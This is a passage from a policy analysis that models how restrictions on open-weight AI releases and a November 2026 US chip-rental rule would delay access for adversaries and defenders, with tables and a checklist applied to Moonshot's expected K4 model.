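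| Open releases by other developers | Adversaries' rate | Defenders' rate | Adversaries' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Adversaries without a substitute after a year | Defenders without a substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 39% | 50% |
| Half the usual pace | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.33 years | 2.00 years | 47% | 61% |
| None | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.82 years | 3.33 years | 58% | 74% |

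When open releases slow to half their usual pace, adversaries wait about three months longer and defenders about seven. The slowdown reduces both groups' rates of gaining access by the same amount, but the added delay is longer for defenders because they have fewer other routes. A restriction that slows open models may therefore delay the defenders it was meant to protect more than the adversaries it targeted. This result assumes that adversaries have better alternatives to open models. They would lose more of their advantage if a control also blocked distillation and theft.

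Commey warns that this comparison leaves out a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have few skills and would not look for a substitute. Their rate is close to zero, so if the developer withheld its model, almost all of them would still lack the capability after a year. An open release would give it to nearly all of them at once. If they do enough harm, restriction is the better policy even though it delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries, though that doesn't show how skilled the hackers were.

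Commey tested how much such assumptions matter by comparing four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was the best policy in 44 per cent of combinations, giving selected defenders the model first in 31 per cent, keeping it under the developer's control in 18 per cent, and publishing it with minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in under 3 per cent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38 per cent of those with the most. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities, and wider ranges made developer control look much better.

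Defenders also have to turn access into protection. After downloading a model, they must still find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it, while an attacker may need only one unpatched system. In Commey's model, if both groups receive the weights at the same moment, immediate release is better than giving defenders a head start only when defenders put the weights to use sooner than attackers do.

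### A procedure, applied to the November 2026 rule

Commey recommends that reviewers of a release name the groups it affects, list each group's other ways to get the capability, and state what evidence would justify reopening the decision. The same approach works for a proposed restriction if the analyst adds the six conditions. The table applies this approach to the American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, using evidence available in early December 2026.

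| Question | Answer for the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Which capability, and over what period? | That of the next Chinese flagships, such as Moonshot's K4, up to the end of 2027 |
| What would happen without the rule? | Moonshot would probably release K4 around January 2027, going by its earlier schedule |
| Does the rule limit training or serving? | Mainly training, though developers may also have fewer machines abroad for serving |
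| How cheaply can others copy the product? | Very cheaply if Moonshot publishes K4; only by distillation if it does not |
| How close is the nearest substitute? | Fairly close for many tasks; K3.1 Pro is already available, but it will fall further behind |
| Who can run it? | Large hosts and well-equipped organisations; the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries |
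| Will investors accept the lost income? | Probably in the short term; the January share sales will be a test |
| Will Beijing allow publication? | Probably, but K4 would need a licence under the draft if it has two trillion parameters or more |
| Who waits longest? | Probably defenders who rely on open models, if releases slow down |

These answers suggest that during 2027 the rule is more likely to delay the capability than to spread it. One person familiar with Moonshot expects K4 in the middle of the year if the company loses all its overseas computing. In that case, people would wait about six months longer for K4 than without the rule. The rule could still spread the capability if a shortage of machines led Moonshot to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. But Moonshot published K3 before the rule existed, so it would probably have published K4 anyway.

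The estimate depends on one unnamed source and on how strictly BIS enforces the rule. If BIS grants data centres most of the licences they need, K4 may arrive nearly on time.

An analyst should decide in advance which observations would change the judgement. A late but open K4 would support the view that the rule slows diffusion, provided Moonshot has lost much of its overseas computing. A closed K4 would be harder to interpret, because investors, Chinese regulators or Moonshot's lead over other open models might have caused the change. The strongest evidence that the rule had spread the capability would be a developer that had planned to keep a finished model closed, lost the machines to serve it, and then published the weights.
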